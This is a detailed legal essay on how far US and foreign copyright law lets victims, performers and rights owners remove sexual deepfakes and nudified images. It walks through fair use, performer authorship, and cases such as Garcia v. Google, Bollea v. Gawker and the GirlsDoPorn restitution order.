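The best argument for a maker of sexual fakes may be that they don't compete with the original footage. Someone looking for a fake sex video of a particular actress won't buy the studio's film instead, and a fan of the original performer won't be satisfied with the fake. If the scene was already free on a porn site, the studio may be unable to show any lost sales. The maker could also argue that his video is about the actress, while the original film had nothing to do with her.

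*Warhol* makes it hard for him to rely on that difference. The film and the fake have the same purpose, sexual entertainment, and the fake makes no comment on the film or the studio. He used existing footage because it was easier than filming his own, and under *Campbell*, wanting "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh" is a poor excuse for borrowing a work. The second and third factors also favour the studio, because a staged film is more creative than a video of a street fight and he took all of it. If the source footage is a leaked private recording, the second factor favours its owner even more, because courts allow much less copying of unpublished work.

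The studio can also argue that the swap harms its market. Courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and a viewer who only wants a sex scene may be content with a free fake that shows the same one. The studio also has the right to sell altered versions of its own film, so if porn companies start licensing footage for swaps, makers who don't pay will deprive them of that income. The evidence of lost sales might be thin, but the studio should usually win because the maker has the burden of proving fair use and would have to overcome the three other factors.

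None of the four fair use factors concerns the streamer whose face he used, so neither her humiliation nor her consent would affect whether the copying was fair. If she had put her own face on the performer and posted the result, the studio would have the same claim against her.

Many makers would never come to court to argue any of this. Two of the three *Romanova* judges thought a court could cautiously consider fair use for an absent defendant when the defence is obvious from the complaint. The third, Judge Richard Sullivan, would have reversed simply because the trial judge had raised a defence that nobody had asserted. The disagreement would seldom matter to the owner of a sex film, since fair use is far from obvious in such a case.

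### Satire

A satirical swap has a better chance of being fair use, particularly if it makes fun of the footage. In *Leibovitz v. Paramount Pictures* (1998), Paramount had advertised a comedy with a picture of the actor Leslie Nielsen's face on a naked, pregnant woman's body, imitating Annie Leibovitz's famous *Vanity Fair* cover of Demi Moore. The Second Circuit found fair use because the smirking face mocked the seriousness of the original. Paramount had photographed another pregnant model instead of copying Leibovitz's picture directly, so this wasn't a typical face swap, but the reasoning would apply to a swap that ridiculed its source footage.

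Most political face swaps comment on the politician, not the source footage. Suppose someone puts a senator's face into a well-known film scene to make the senator look foolish. The creator can argue that the joke depends on the audience knowing the scene, that he took only a few seconds, and that nobody would watch his clip instead of the film. The studio can reply that another scene, or one he filmed himself, would have worked just as well. Before *Warhol*, the creator would probably have won. He still might, because a short clip does little harm to the market for a film, but he now has to explain why he needed that scene.

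A satirist is in a stronger position if the person he is mocking made the footage. In *Santos v. Kimmel* (2025), the former congressman George Santos sold personalised video messages, and the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show ordered absurd ones under false names and broadcast them to ridicule him. Merchant & Gould's *Second Circuit Affirms Fair Use By Jimmy Kimmel* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Kimmel. Under *Romanova*, comment on a work's author is an accepted reason for copying it, so someone who altered a politician's own campaign video to mock him could rely on both decisions. Leval also suggested that copyright should give less help to an owner who sues to hide something of public importance rather than to protect sales. That might help a satirist sued by a politician, but not the maker of a sexual fake, which reveals nothing the public needs to know.

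### Face-swap apps

Some apps offer a library of clips that users can insert their own faces into. The company behind such an app has itself copied every clip, usually to sell memberships or advertising. It could argue that the clips are short and that a user's playful version doesn't harm the film. But a user who appears in a film scene isn't commenting on it, and the company could have paid the owner for a licence. The best-known US lawsuit over an app like this, *Young v. NeoCortext*, concerned a reality television contestant's likeness, not the copyright in the clips.

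If users upload the footage themselves, they do the copying, and after *Cox* the company is less likely to be liable for it. A user who swaps his own face into a film at home and shows nobody perhaps has the best fair use argument. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later. But those viewers were already entitled to watch the programmes, and the comparison largely fails once the user posts his version.

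Finding the source footage on YouTube doesn't give the maker of a face swap permission to alter it. Richardson lost one part of his case because a partner had uploaded an interview to YouTube, whose terms let other users show videos through YouTube's player. Those terms grant no right to use a video outside the service, so they wouldn't cover someone who downloaded the interview and replaced a face.

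### The Shanghai ruling

A court in Shanghai has decided a case about a face-swapping app with its own library of videos. The official summary in the Supreme People's Court's *Supreme Court Releases 2024 Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts* (2025) identifies the photographer only as Chen and the app as "X Yan". Chen had posted 13 videos of a woman in ancient costume, each about ten seconds long, on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The company behind the app offered 13 videos with basically the same scenes, camera shots, styling and movements, in which only the facial features differed. Users who watched an advertisement or bought a membership could put their own faces into the videos and save the results. Chen asked the court to order the company to stop, apologise and pay 50,000 yuan, including 2,000 for expenses.

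The Jiading District People's Court found that the originals were audiovisual works, because Chen had made original choices in arranging the content and selecting scenes and camera angles. It then held that the company's versions were substantially similar to the originals and that the company had infringed Chen's "right of information network dissemination", the exclusive right to make a work available online for people to use when and where they like.

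The court rejected the company's defences that the swap was an original adaptation and that it was fair use. It also rejected "technological neutrality", the argument that a provider shouldn't be liable for a tool that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. The summary gives little reasoning on each defence, but it stresses that the company used face swapping as its selling point and supplied the footage as well as the technology. A company that supplied only the software might therefore have a better defence.

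The court awarded 7,500 yuan (about $1,040) for losses and expenses, 15% of the amount Chen claimed and about $80 a video. During the case, the company deleted the videos, completed China's required algorithm registration, and promised to follow the court's recommendations. Chen then dropped the demands for an order to stop and an apology. MLex's *Shanghai AI face-swapping tech company loses copyright case* (2025) attributes the low award to these corrective measures, though the official summary doesn't explain how the court arrived at the figure. Neither side appealed.

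The ruling came from a district court, but China's highest court gave it wider importance in April 2025 by choosing it as one of eight "typical" cases. According to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Intellectual Property Cases in People's Courts* (2025), such cases help ensure that courts treat similar disputes alike. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, who would apply their own fair use test. But a US court would have to make the same comparison of the videos, and would probably also find that changing only the faces leaves them substantially similar.

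The people in the footage have separate claims. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on another face-swap app that had used a plaintiff's video. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) reports that the court found the company had misused the plaintiff's personal information but had not violated their right to control their portrait.

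### Arrests in Japan

Japanese police have used copyright law against makers of sexual face swaps. In 2020 they made an arrest for both defamation and copyright violation over videos on Twitter and paid sites that put celebrities' faces on adult performers, according to Monolith Law Office's *How to Identify the Creator and Remove the Video*. Gizmodo also reports that arrests that year led to charges under both laws. Police arrested three more men in 2020 over 215 face-swapped videos on a pay-per-view site, but the South China Morning Post's *Celebrity deepfake porn cases in Japan point to rise in sex-related cybercrime* mentions only defamation in that case.

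Ueda (2023), writing in a Japanese law journal, cites Tokyo District Court judgments from December 2020 and September 2021 that treated face-swapped porn as criminal defamation. In the second, the court reasoned that the video falsely presented the victim as having appeared in an adult film. Ueda reports no ruling on the copyright charges, so the arrests show that police considered the swaps infringing, but not that a judge agreed.

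Ueda also explains why police would turn to such general laws. Japan's revenge porn statute covers only photographed images of the victim's own body, so it doesn't help a person whose face was put on another body. The performer can seldom use it either, because she normally agreed to publication when she made the film.

Copyright may matter less to the police when people no longer need someone else's film to make fakes. In January 2026, Tokyo police arrested a man they believed had uploaded at least 2,200 fake sexual images of celebrities and earned about 11 million yen from them. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* reports that the suspected offence was posting 14 obscene images, which doesn't depend on who owned the pictures he used.

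## Does the person who was harmed own any of the copied material?

The person who was harmed usually owns none of the copied material. The woman whose face appears in a face swap had no part in making the source footage, so she has no copyright in it. Only the owner can send a takedown notice or authorise somebody else to send one. The streamer would have to find out which film the stranger had used, then persuade the studio to help her. Uploaders seldom have a reason to name the film. Han and colleagues found that more than 90% of the videos on MrDeepFakes named the celebrity whose face they showed, which is what visitors searched for.

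Few celebrities own the copyright in the interviews and publicity photographs that deepfake makers take their faces from, although an article on the R Street Institute's site argues that deepfakes also infringe celebrities' copyrights because they use this material. The streamer does own her broadcasts, but that helps her little because the finished video contains none of their frames. The stranger's copies of the broadcasts are on his own computer, where no website can remove them.

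Her broadcasts would matter more if somebody posted a faceset made from them, because a faceset consists of actual copies. Han and colleagues counted 711 forum threads about sharing facesets, and about four in five linked to file-sharing sites. The copyright owner could ask those sites to remove the files, which would make new fakes harder to produce but leave existing ones up.

Who can use copyright therefore depends on what the maker started from.

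| What the maker used | Who owns it | Who is harmed | Who can send a valid notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A studio's film, with a new face | The studio | The person whose face appears, the performer, and the studio if it loses sales | The studio |
| An independent creator's own video, with a new face | The creator | The person whose face appears, and the creator as both performer and owner | The creator |
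| A selfie, nudified | The person who took it | The same person | The same person |
| A press photograph, nudified | The photographer or his employer | The person in the photograph | The photographer or his employer |
| No source footage: a generator fine-tuned on pictures of her | Whoever took the training pictures | The person depicted, and perhaps performers whose work trained the generator | Probably nobody for the generated image; the pictures' owners for any posted copies of them |

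### Why appearing in a film gives no copyright in it

The performer at least appears in the source footage, but that alone doesn't make her an owner. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Garcia v. Google* (2015). In 2011 Cindy Lee Garcia earned $500 for a small part in what she believed was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. The film-maker, Mark Basseley Youssef, instead put five seconds of her performance into a trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, an attack on the Prophet Muhammad, and dubbed over her two lines so that she seemed to ask whether Muhammad was a child molester. After the trailer spread in Arabic, an Egyptian cleric issued a fatwa calling for the deaths of everyone involved, and Garcia received death threats.

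She sent Google, which owns YouTube, five takedown notices claiming copyright in her performance, but Google left the video up. She then sued in a California state court for invasion of privacy, false light and violation of her right of publicity. After the judge refused an emergency order, she dropped that case and sued in federal court, where she asked for an injunction on copyright grounds alone. The trial judge refused, but two of three appeal judges ordered Google to remove the video. A commentary on JD Supra explains that their ruling allowed an actress to send a takedown notice for her own performance without being an author of the film. In May 2015 a panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order.

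The majority treated a film as a single work, not a collection of separate performances. The Copyright Office had already refused to register Garcia's part separately for that reason. If every contributor owned a piece, the judges wrote, a film could have thousands of copyright owners, as with the 20,000 extras in the *Lord of the Rings* films, and distributors could never be sure they had everyone's permission. The majority also said that copyright belongs to an author who records the work or authorises someone else to record it. Youssef and his crew had recorded Garcia, and since she said she had never agreed to the film they made, she could hardly argue that they had recorded it on her authority.

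Judge Alex Kozinski, who had written the earlier ruling, dissented. He thought a performer could be an author without operating the camera, and asked whether Jimi Hendrix had no copyright in his concert recordings because he played the guitar but didn't run the recorder. He argued that if a scene isn't a work in its own right, a crew member could steal a film's unused takes and show them for profit. He also thought that recognising actors' rights would cause little disruption, because most actors sign their rights away and most of the others have implicitly let the producer use their performances. His position therefore offers porn performers very little, since a woman who signed a standard studio contract would have no claim under either opinion.

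Garcia wanted an order forcing Google to act before trial, so she had to show that the law clearly favoured her. The court held only that it didn't, and made no final decision on whether actors can own their performances. Judge Paul Watford would have avoided the copyright question. But within weeks, in *16 Casa Duse v. Merkin*, the Second Circuit relied on the ruling when it held that a film's director had no separate copyright in what he contributed. A performer without a contract would now probably lose in both New York and California.

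People in photographs have not gained ownership either. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, setting and light. Subotnik (2016), in *The Author Was Not an Author*, follows the question from Wilde to Garcia and concludes that the people pictured have not shared in the copyright.

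The *Garcia* majority also held that death threats and emotional distress were the wrong kind of harm for a copyright injunction, which protects an author's interest in the work. It cited a Florida judge who had refused to stop the website Gawker from showing a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, because the harm Hogan described was personal. The judges left open whether a court could consider such harm if the copyright claim were strong. This part of the ruling matters only in lawsuits, because the sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to show harm.

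### The performer as a second victim

Garcia's complaint resembles that of a porn performer whose film someone uses for a face swap. Each agreed to appear in one film, then found that someone had turned it into another. In many European countries, authors can object to distortions of their work. US law gives no such right over films, and even if it did, a performer who isn't an author couldn't use it.

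Makers choose performers with some care, and members of MrDeepFakes exchanged information about which sex workers' bodies matched which celebrities. The site's rules also treated professional porn as a more acceptable source than other footage. Someone who uploaded a scene of rape or abuse could expect a warning if the source footage was professional porn, and a ban if it wasn't.

Jennifer, who found a stranger's face on her old video, is now a psychotherapist in New York. She told MIT Technology Review that it was terrible to know she was "part of somebody else's abuse", and compared it to a new form of sexual violence. She had never seen anyone ask whether a deepfake might traumatise the person whose body it shows. A law professor quoted in the same article calls such performers the "forgotten victims" of sexual deepfakes.

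Some performers' own faces are also used in fakes. Of the 1,942 people shown most often in MrDeepFakes videos, 65 were sex workers. One buyer on the site asked for a video of a porn performer in a type of scene she had never filmed, made from footage of another performer who looked like her. The actor Octavia Red, who doesn't film anal scenes, told MIT Technology Review she was sure fakes of her doing so existed. She worries that viewers will watch those instead of subscribing to her sites.

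Most of the lawyers and legal experts interviewed for that article thought copyright was still a performer's best way to get a face-swapped video removed. One reason is that the alternatives depend on proving whose body is in the video. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that without some unique mark, US law doesn't really treat the video as an invasion of the performer's privacy, because nobody can say whose body it is. In a 2018 study of court cases, he found that some victims of intimate imagery won by suing for intentional infliction of emotional distress. But that claim also requires an identifiable person, and some laws require an intent to harm her, which may be absent if the video's maker only wanted a body to put under a celebrity's face.

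A copyright owner has to prove that the footage is the same, which can be easier. Tattoos can help prove this. The lawyer Corey Silverstein had a client with a very well-known tattoo, and he used a DMCA subpoena to identify the person who had posted her video. That person then removed it voluntarily. Silverstein says such successes are becoming rare because the sites that host pirated videos often hide who runs them.

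### Performers who own their videos and performers who don't

Whether a performer can use copyright this way depends on what she signed. A performer under a standard studio contract can't send a takedown notice on her own. Some authors who sign away a copyright can reclaim it after 35 years, but a performer whose contract made the film a work made for hire can't, because she was never legally its author. She may be able to acquire the copyright another way, as women deceived by the porn company GirlsDoPorn did through the courts.

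An independent creator who films herself owns the copyright in the footage. The creator Allie Eve Knox told MIT Technology Review that independents pay for equipment and locations and spend hours on editing and marketing. If two creators make a video together without a written agreement, they often own it jointly, and either can then act against a copy.

Carolina Samani, a creator in Miami, appears to have been in this stronger position. Fortune (2024) reports that someone calling herself Julia Rossi took Samani's content, replaced the face and used the results to sell porn. Samani was the main victim, since the fake account profited from her work while hiding that it was hers. She reported the account to Instagram several times, but it stayed up for many months, until Fortune was investigating. Fortune also quotes a man named Anand, who said that creators' complaints had failed because the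 images counted as "transformative works". That argument is weak after *Warhol*, since the copier had the same purpose as the original creator.

Complaining can be risky even for a person who owns the footage. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation of sex workers and deepfakes, found that platforms usually ask for identifying information before they remove something, which can expose a person who works under another name. A removal firm can sign the notices for her, but it charges a fee, and all the sex workers interviewed had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise.

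### Nudified selfies and other people's photographs

A nudified selfie is the simplest case for copyright. The woman who took the picture owns it and is also the person harmed, so she can send a takedown notice without anyone else's permission.

The strength of her claim depends on how much of her photograph is left in the fake. If the software replaces only her clothes, the framing, light and background are still hers. AlgorithmWatch describes how much can remain in the case of Annie (not her real name), a sex worker from Poland whose former girlfriend sent nudified images of her to the family. The images also spread online. The original photographs had shown parts of Annie's house and neighbourhood, and eventually her address got out and she had to move. The same details would help whoever took the photographs to prove copying.

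If the software keeps only the face and generates the body and the room, the copyright claim is much weaker, because the face alone shows few of the photographer's choices. The owner could cite the angle and the light on the skin, but a court might find that too little to protect.

Many of the photographs people post of themselves aren't selfies, and the copyright in those probably belongs to whoever took them, even a passer-by. If a friend took the picture, the friend can easily fix this by authorising the person in it to send a takedown notice, or by transferring the copyright to them in a short signed document. If the person may want to sue, the document should also transfer claims over past infringements.

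The victim's position is worse if the photographer made the fake. A man who photographed his girlfriend and later nudified the picture has copied his own work, so he hasn't infringed anyone's copyright. If she sent a takedown notice, he could truthfully deny infringement in a counter-notice.

Newspapers and picture agencies make money by licensing press photographs, so they have a commercial reason to stop unlicensed copies. But nudified pictures are often of politicians, journalists and actresses, and an agency that owns thousands of pictures of them won't necessarily look for this kind of copy. The woman in the photograph would have to find out who owns it and ask them to act. In early 2026, more than twenty accounts on X posted images that Grok had made of Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed. For a victim like her, tracing the owner of each original picture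 would be a lot of work.

### When the maker copied only training pictures

People who want fakes without source footage mostly can't get them from the big commercial generators, because most of these have safeguards meant to block intimate imagery made without consent (Louk 2026, *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*). They usually turn to downloadable models instead. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that people downloaded sexual versions of the generator Stable Diffusion more than 400,000 times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

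Suppose someone fine-tunes such a generator on thirty of a woman's selfies and posts a naked image of her in a pose and a room that appear in none of them. He copied the selfies to train the model, and she could sue him for that if she could identify him and prove the copying, though he might argue that training is fair use. Getting the image removed is harder, because a takedown notice has to identify infringing material on the website.

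The best argument for a takedown is that the image exists only because of her photographs, so it is a derivative work. US courts have been unreceptive to arguments like this. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), several writers, including Sarah Silverman, argued that all of a language model's output was an infringing derivative of the books used to train it. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim because they hadn't shown that any of the output resembled their books. Image generators should be treated the same way. She has a claim if the naked picture reproduces the composition of one of her selfies, which can happen when a model trains on very few pictures, but not if it shares only her face. A website might remove the picture anyway, since it doesn't have to check her claim.

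She might do better to ask for the removal of the model, on the argument that a model which can reproduce its training pictures contains copies of them, even though nobody can open the file and look at them. European courts gave conflicting answers in November 2025. An English judge held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce almost word for word. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model that could reproduce the woman's selfies would contain copies of them. Removing the model would stop other people from downloading it there and making more images of her, which may help her more than removing any one image.

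Performers whose work helped to train a general generator have a weaker case than this woman. They usually can't prove that the developer used their films, and even if they could, a body that combines features learned from thousands of people wouldn't be a copy of any one performer's video. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in MIT Technology Review that using performers' old work like this is ethically doubtful even if it turns out to be fair use, because they could not have expected it when they agreed to film. Performers can't use copyright notices to enforce that objection.

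### Do owners go after face swaps?

Many copyright owners do pursue face-swapped copies, but mainly because they pursue every unpaid copy. Takedown Piracy, a company that removes pirated porn for studios and creators, makes a digital fingerprint of each client's video by recording tens of thousands of small visual details. The fingerprint still matches if a pirate alters the video or replaces a performer's face. According to Reba Rocket, the company's chief operating and marketing officer, it has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and has had 130 million removed from Google, often before clients knew about the copies. She hasn't tracked how many of them were face swaps.

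A woman whose face is in one of those videos benefits from this work without having asked for it, and she may never learn that the fake existed. But hiring the same firm herself wouldn't help her if somebody else owned the source footage.

The adult industry increasingly treats AI fakes as part of piracy. *Porn Piracy* (2026), from the trade publication XBIZ, lists generative AI among pirates' tools, along with bots and scrapers. Creators have also begun to organise their own protection. The public broadcaster KQED interviewed Morgan, who comes from the porn industry, and Zander, who doesn't make explicit content. The two teamed up in late 2025 to build a service that protects other creators.

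A copyright owner still has several reasons not to pursue a particular fake. A studio that gives its films away on free sites may lose nothing when someone posts an altered version, and pursuing a fake of a stranger takes staff time and brings in no money. Some producers have gone out of business. One MrDeepFakes moderator specialised in putting current celebrities into porn from the 1970s, and some of that footage may have no copyright owner, because films published in the United States before 1978 without a copyright notice generally lost their protection.

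Copyright owners can also decide to sell face swaps themselves. The R Street Institute's *An adult film company wants to put users into deepfake porn* describes a company that plans to do so. Customers who insert their own faces have at least agreed to it, but the same films and software would work with anyone's face. If a studio licenses its footage for swaps, using the footage doesn't infringe its copyright, so a woman who finds her face in the result can't get anyone to send a valid takedown notice.

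## What have victims achieved when they did own the copyright?

Some victims own the copyright because they took the pictures themselves, acquired the rights from whoever did, or received them from a court. They have persuaded websites to remove images, and a few have won money. Nearly all of them were fighting over real pictures, but the women whom a company called GirlsDoPorn tricked into making sex films later had their footage used in face swaps too.

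### How many victims took the pictures themselves?

In 2014, only nine US states had laws aimed at revenge porn, and most victims wanted above all to get their pictures offline. Levendowski, then a law student at New York University, argued that copyright law already let them do this, because an estimated 80% of revenge porn images were selfies and the woman who takes a selfie owns its copyright.

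Hunter Moore, who ran the revenge porn site IsAnyoneUp, claimed that a woman who sends someone a nude picture has made a gift of it and no longer owns it. He confused the picture with the copyright, since the recipient owns at most that one copy. Levendowski also pointed out that copyright includes the right not to publish. J. D. Salinger kept some of his stories out of print, and a woman who sends a selfie to one person has made a similar choice about who may see it.

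The 80% figure comes from a September 2013 press release by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group. The group wanted California's legislature to change a revenge porn bill that left out pictures victims had taken of themselves, according to BuzzFeed News' *California's Proposed Anti-"Revenge Porn" Bill Criticized For Not Going Far Enough*. The group's founder, Holly Jacobs, herself a victim, said the bill wouldn't cover "up to 80%" of victims, Marie Claire reported. In Levendowski's article, this upper limit became the result of a survey of 864 victims in which more than 80% of the images were selfies.

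The group's later published results don't quite support this. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Revenge Porn Statistics* (2014) counts only 361 victims, although the survey ran until December 2013, three months after the press release. Of those victims, 83% said they had taken nude pictures or videos of themselves and shared them with someone. But the posted picture may not have been one of these. A woman could have sent her boyfriend selfies and later found a video online that he had filmed. Of all 1,606 respondents, 61% said they had shared such pictures. The respondents were all visitors to the campaign's website who had chosen to take part.

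Levendowski's footnotes narrow the claim further. They give estimates that hackers obtained about 40% of such images, that 12% were edited, and that 10% of victims didn't know someone was filming them. She says her article analyses only the remaining 36%. If the 80% applied just to that group, its selfies would make up about 29% of the total, although many hacked pictures must be selfies too. A large share of revenge porn victims probably own the copyright, but nobody has shown that most of them do.

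Owning the copyright also helps only if the victim can send a takedown notice to whoever hosts the picture. *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017) surveyed 3,044 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements, with a quota for each state. The sample still wasn't nationally representative, but it didn't depend on people seeking out a campaign's website. Of the participants, 8% said someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent. Among the 159 who admitted sharing such an image of someone else, 79% said they had only been showing friends and hadn't meant to hurt anyone. If they shared it by text message, the copyright owner had no website to send a notice to.

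The share of victims who own the copyright must be far lower for face swaps than for revenge porn, because the woman whose face appears almost never filmed the source footage. Levendowski's argument applies more directly to nudified selfies.

### An ex-boyfriend in Virginia

A former law student, identified in court records as Jane Doe, used copyright to get pictures removed and win damages. She began dating David Elam in Los Angeles in late 2012. After he moved to Virginia, she sent him sexual photos and videos at his request. By her account, he agreed to keep them private. They broke up in May 2013, and she said he threatened to ruin her life.

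He then set up a profile in her name on the dating site OkCupid, with her phone number and address, according to her complaint. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that about 30 strangers contacted her and that one said he was on his way to her home. Her pictures also appeared on porn sites, and Elam sent links to her mother and a classmate. She obtained a restraining order that required him to remove the material, but he carried on.

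Doe had registered the copyright in most of the material by July 2013, when it reached a revenge porn site. Her registrations enabled her to get pictures removed from some websites, according to CBS News' *Woman Awarded $6.45M In Revenge Porn Case*. The article also reports that some sites refuse to remove a picture taken with consent unless the person in it has registered the copyright, which is more than the law requires.

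She sued Elam in federal court in 2014. He never responded, and in April 2018 Judge Philip Gutierrez entered a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't contest the case. ABA Journal's *Former law student obtains $6.45M judgment in revenge porn case* reports that the judge awarded her $3 million in compensation, $3 million to punish Elam, and $450,000 for copyright infringement. He also ordered Elam to destroy the pictures.

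The copyright portion equals the maximum statutory damages for three works, at $150,000 each, but was only 7% of the total. The rest was for emotional distress and other harm Elam caused. Nobody argued his side, so the case is weak evidence of how a contested claim would go, and a private person is unlikely to have $6.45 million. The registrations were of more practical use in helping her with websites that weren't part of the lawsuit.

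She also had free help from the law firm K&L Gates, which runs a project for victims of intimate images shared without consent. Few victims can sue without such help. Levendowski quotes Moore boasting that it would cost someone $50,000 to get him into court.

### Buying the copyright from the photographer

Catherine Bosley, a television news anchor in Ohio, danced nude in a wet T-shirt contest while on holiday in Florida in 2003. An amateur photographer took pictures without her knowledge and posted them on his website, and she lost her job. She then acquired the copyright from him and registered it in 2004, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Balsley v. LFP, Inc.* (Balsley is her other surname).

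Two years later, *Hustler* printed one of the pictures in a regular feature called "Hot News Babes". The issue grossed more than $1 million, according to Midpage's *Catherine Balsley v. LFP, Inc*. Bosley found out in 2008 and sued the publisher. A jury awarded her $135,000, though it found that the infringement wasn't wilful.

She had few other claims. The picture was real, so it was hard to call it a false statement, and she had danced in front of an audience, which would have weakened a privacy claim. A copyright claim did not depend on whether the picture was true or private.

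The publisher argued fair use, describing the feature as informative, noncommercial commentary about Bosley. The jury rejected this, partly because the contest was three years old and no longer news. The publisher also argued that the photographer had posted the picture to show that Bosley took part in the contest, whereas the magazine had used it to illustrate an entertainment story. The Federal Bar Association's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) notes that the court had little trouble deciding that the use was commercial. The ABA Journal reported that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in August 2012.

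Statutory damages for one work can't exceed $30,000 unless the infringement is wilful, so the $135,000 must have reflected actual losses or the publisher's profits. Bosley could collect that much because the infringer was an established company that had sold many magazines, whereas someone who posts a face swap for free has no comparable profits.

It also helped that she owned the copyright before *Hustler* used the picture. A woman who buys the source footage after somebody has put her face into it can still have the video removed, since every copy that remains online needs the new owner's permission. But a studio that still earns money from a film has less reason to sell the copyright than an amateur photographer, who may sell a few holiday pictures cheaply.

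### Hulk Hogan's sex tape

The wrestler Terry Bollea, known as Hulk Hogan, also acquired a copyright after the harm began, but it did not get him an injunction. In October 2012 the gossip site Gawker posted excerpts from a video of him having sex with the wife of his friend Bubba the Love Sponge Clem, a radio host. Someone had recorded it about six years earlier, and Hogan said he hadn't known about the camera. Gawker refused to remove the excerpts.

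Hogan sued for invasion of privacy and other torts. After the judge declined to order the video's removal on those grounds, Hogan added a copyright claim, saying he had recently obtained and registered the copyright. The same judge refused again in *Bollea v. Gawker Media, LLC* (Whittemore, 2012) and doubted that the copyright was valid. Hogan had repeatedly said that he neither knew about the recording nor agreed to it, so his claim had to rest on rights acquired from someone else.

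Whittemore also thought Gawker might well have a fair use defence. It had posted less than two minutes of a thirty-minute tape, including under ten seconds of explicit sex, alongside almost three pages of commentary on celebrity sex, Hogan's public image and the secret recording. Other outlets had already reported on the tape.

Hogan also had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't later repair. He described damage to his relationships and reputation, but Whittemore held that copyright protects the commercial value of a work, not the owner's privacy. Hogan had no plans to release the tape and probably wanted the copyright so that he could destroy it. Whittemore called the claim "a belated attempt to bolster his previous claims" about privacy. He added that courts no longer presume irreparable harm just because someone has infringed a copyright.

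Almost any victim who asks a court to act before trial would face the same problem, since she wants the video removed because it humiliates her, not because it costs her sales. A takedown notice avoids this problem, but notices have less effect on a publisher like Gawker, which posted the excerpts itself and so had no safe harbour to lose.

Hogan dropped his federal case and sued again in Florida state court. That court granted an injunction, but an appeals court reversed it in 2014 as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In 2016 a jury awarded him $140 million for invasion of privacy and related wrongs, not for copyright infringement.

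Copyright briefly helped Hogan's estate after he died in 2025. On September 2 his representatives asked a federal court to stop a documentary about the scandal, which they said contained parts of the tape. Two days later, the day before a planned screening, Judge Tom Barber barred anyone from publishing any portion of the tape. He had heard only the estate's side. He relied entirely on its copyright claim and rejected an argument based on a settlement between Hogan and Clem.

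The order lasted less than two weeks. Barber explains why in *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The film used 14 clips that the producers had taken from old news reports, totalling 38 seconds, or about 2% of the tape. Barber thought this use was "overwhelmingly likely" to be transformative, because the film was about the scandal and wasn't a substitute for the tape. He also found that the people who sued didn't yet have authority to act for the estate, and criticised them for not mentioning Whittemore's ruling.

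Barber and Whittemore both emphasised how little of the tape the defendants had used and how much discussion accompanied it. A face swap usually copies a whole scene with no discussion, so a victim who owned the footage would have a better argument against fair use than Hogan did. She would still have to explain what harm to her copyright needed to be prevented before trial.

### GirlsDoPorn

GirlsDoPorn was a subscription website in San Diego that recruited young women by fraud. The women answered advertisements for modelling jobs, many on Craigslist, and then learned that the work was an "adult" film paying about $5,000. The men who ran the site promised that the film would appear only on DVDs sold abroad, and they paid other women to reassure recruits that this was true.

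When the women arrived in San Diego, the men often cut the fee. If a woman objected, they told her she would have to repay her flight and hotel and get home by herself. A month or two after filming, the men put the video on their site and posted clips on free sites such as Pornhub, where the clips often drew millions of views. The women's classmates, parents and professors saw them. When women complained, the men blocked their phone numbers, and the company's lawyers threatened to sue them.

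The women had signed releases that purported to let the company use the films. Like other performers, they had no copyright to enforce, so they couldn't send valid takedown notices for videos of their own abuse.

Twenty-two of the women sued for fraud, misuse of their likenesses and other wrongs. After a 99-day trial without a jury, Judge Kevin Enright ruled for them in January 2020 and awarded nearly $13 million. Sanford Heisler Sharp's *Victims of Awarded Nearly $13 Million after Ninety-Nine Day Bench Trial* (2020), an announcement by a law firm that represented the women, reports that he also gave them all rights to their videos. He ordered the defendants to stop distributing the videos and to take steps to remove them from the internet.

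The ruling covered only those 22 women, and its removal order applied only to the defendants, not to other people's websites that still had copies. The site's owner, Michael Pratt, had fled before the ruling, when prosecutors charged him and his associates with sex trafficking.

The criminal case extended the copyright remedy to hundreds more women. Ruben Andre Garcia, who recruited women and appeared in the videos with them, pleaded guilty and received a 20-year sentence in June 2021. That December, Judge Janis Sammartino ordered him to compensate the victims. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Restitution Order* (2021) put the gross income from the women's work at $16,922,798, or $42,097 per victim, which implies 402 victims. Other losses brought the total to about $18 million.

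Sammartino also declared the women's releases void, along with every licence or transfer that GirlsDoPorn had given to others, so a website could no longer defend a copy by saying that the company had permitted it. Cancelling a release doesn't make a performer a film's author, so the order also gave each woman back whatever the company had taken from her, "including images, likenesses, videos, and copyrights" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *Court Orders GirlsDoPorn and GirlsDoToys Video Rights and $18 Million in Restitution*, 2021). GirlsDoToys was the company's second site.

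The court kept the list of victims sealed, but a woman who wanted to enforce the order could get a redacted copy to prove her rights to a website without revealing the other women's names. The order might be open to challenge, because Garcia was an employee and probably never owned the copyrights himself. But a website that receives a notice has little reason to raise that point.

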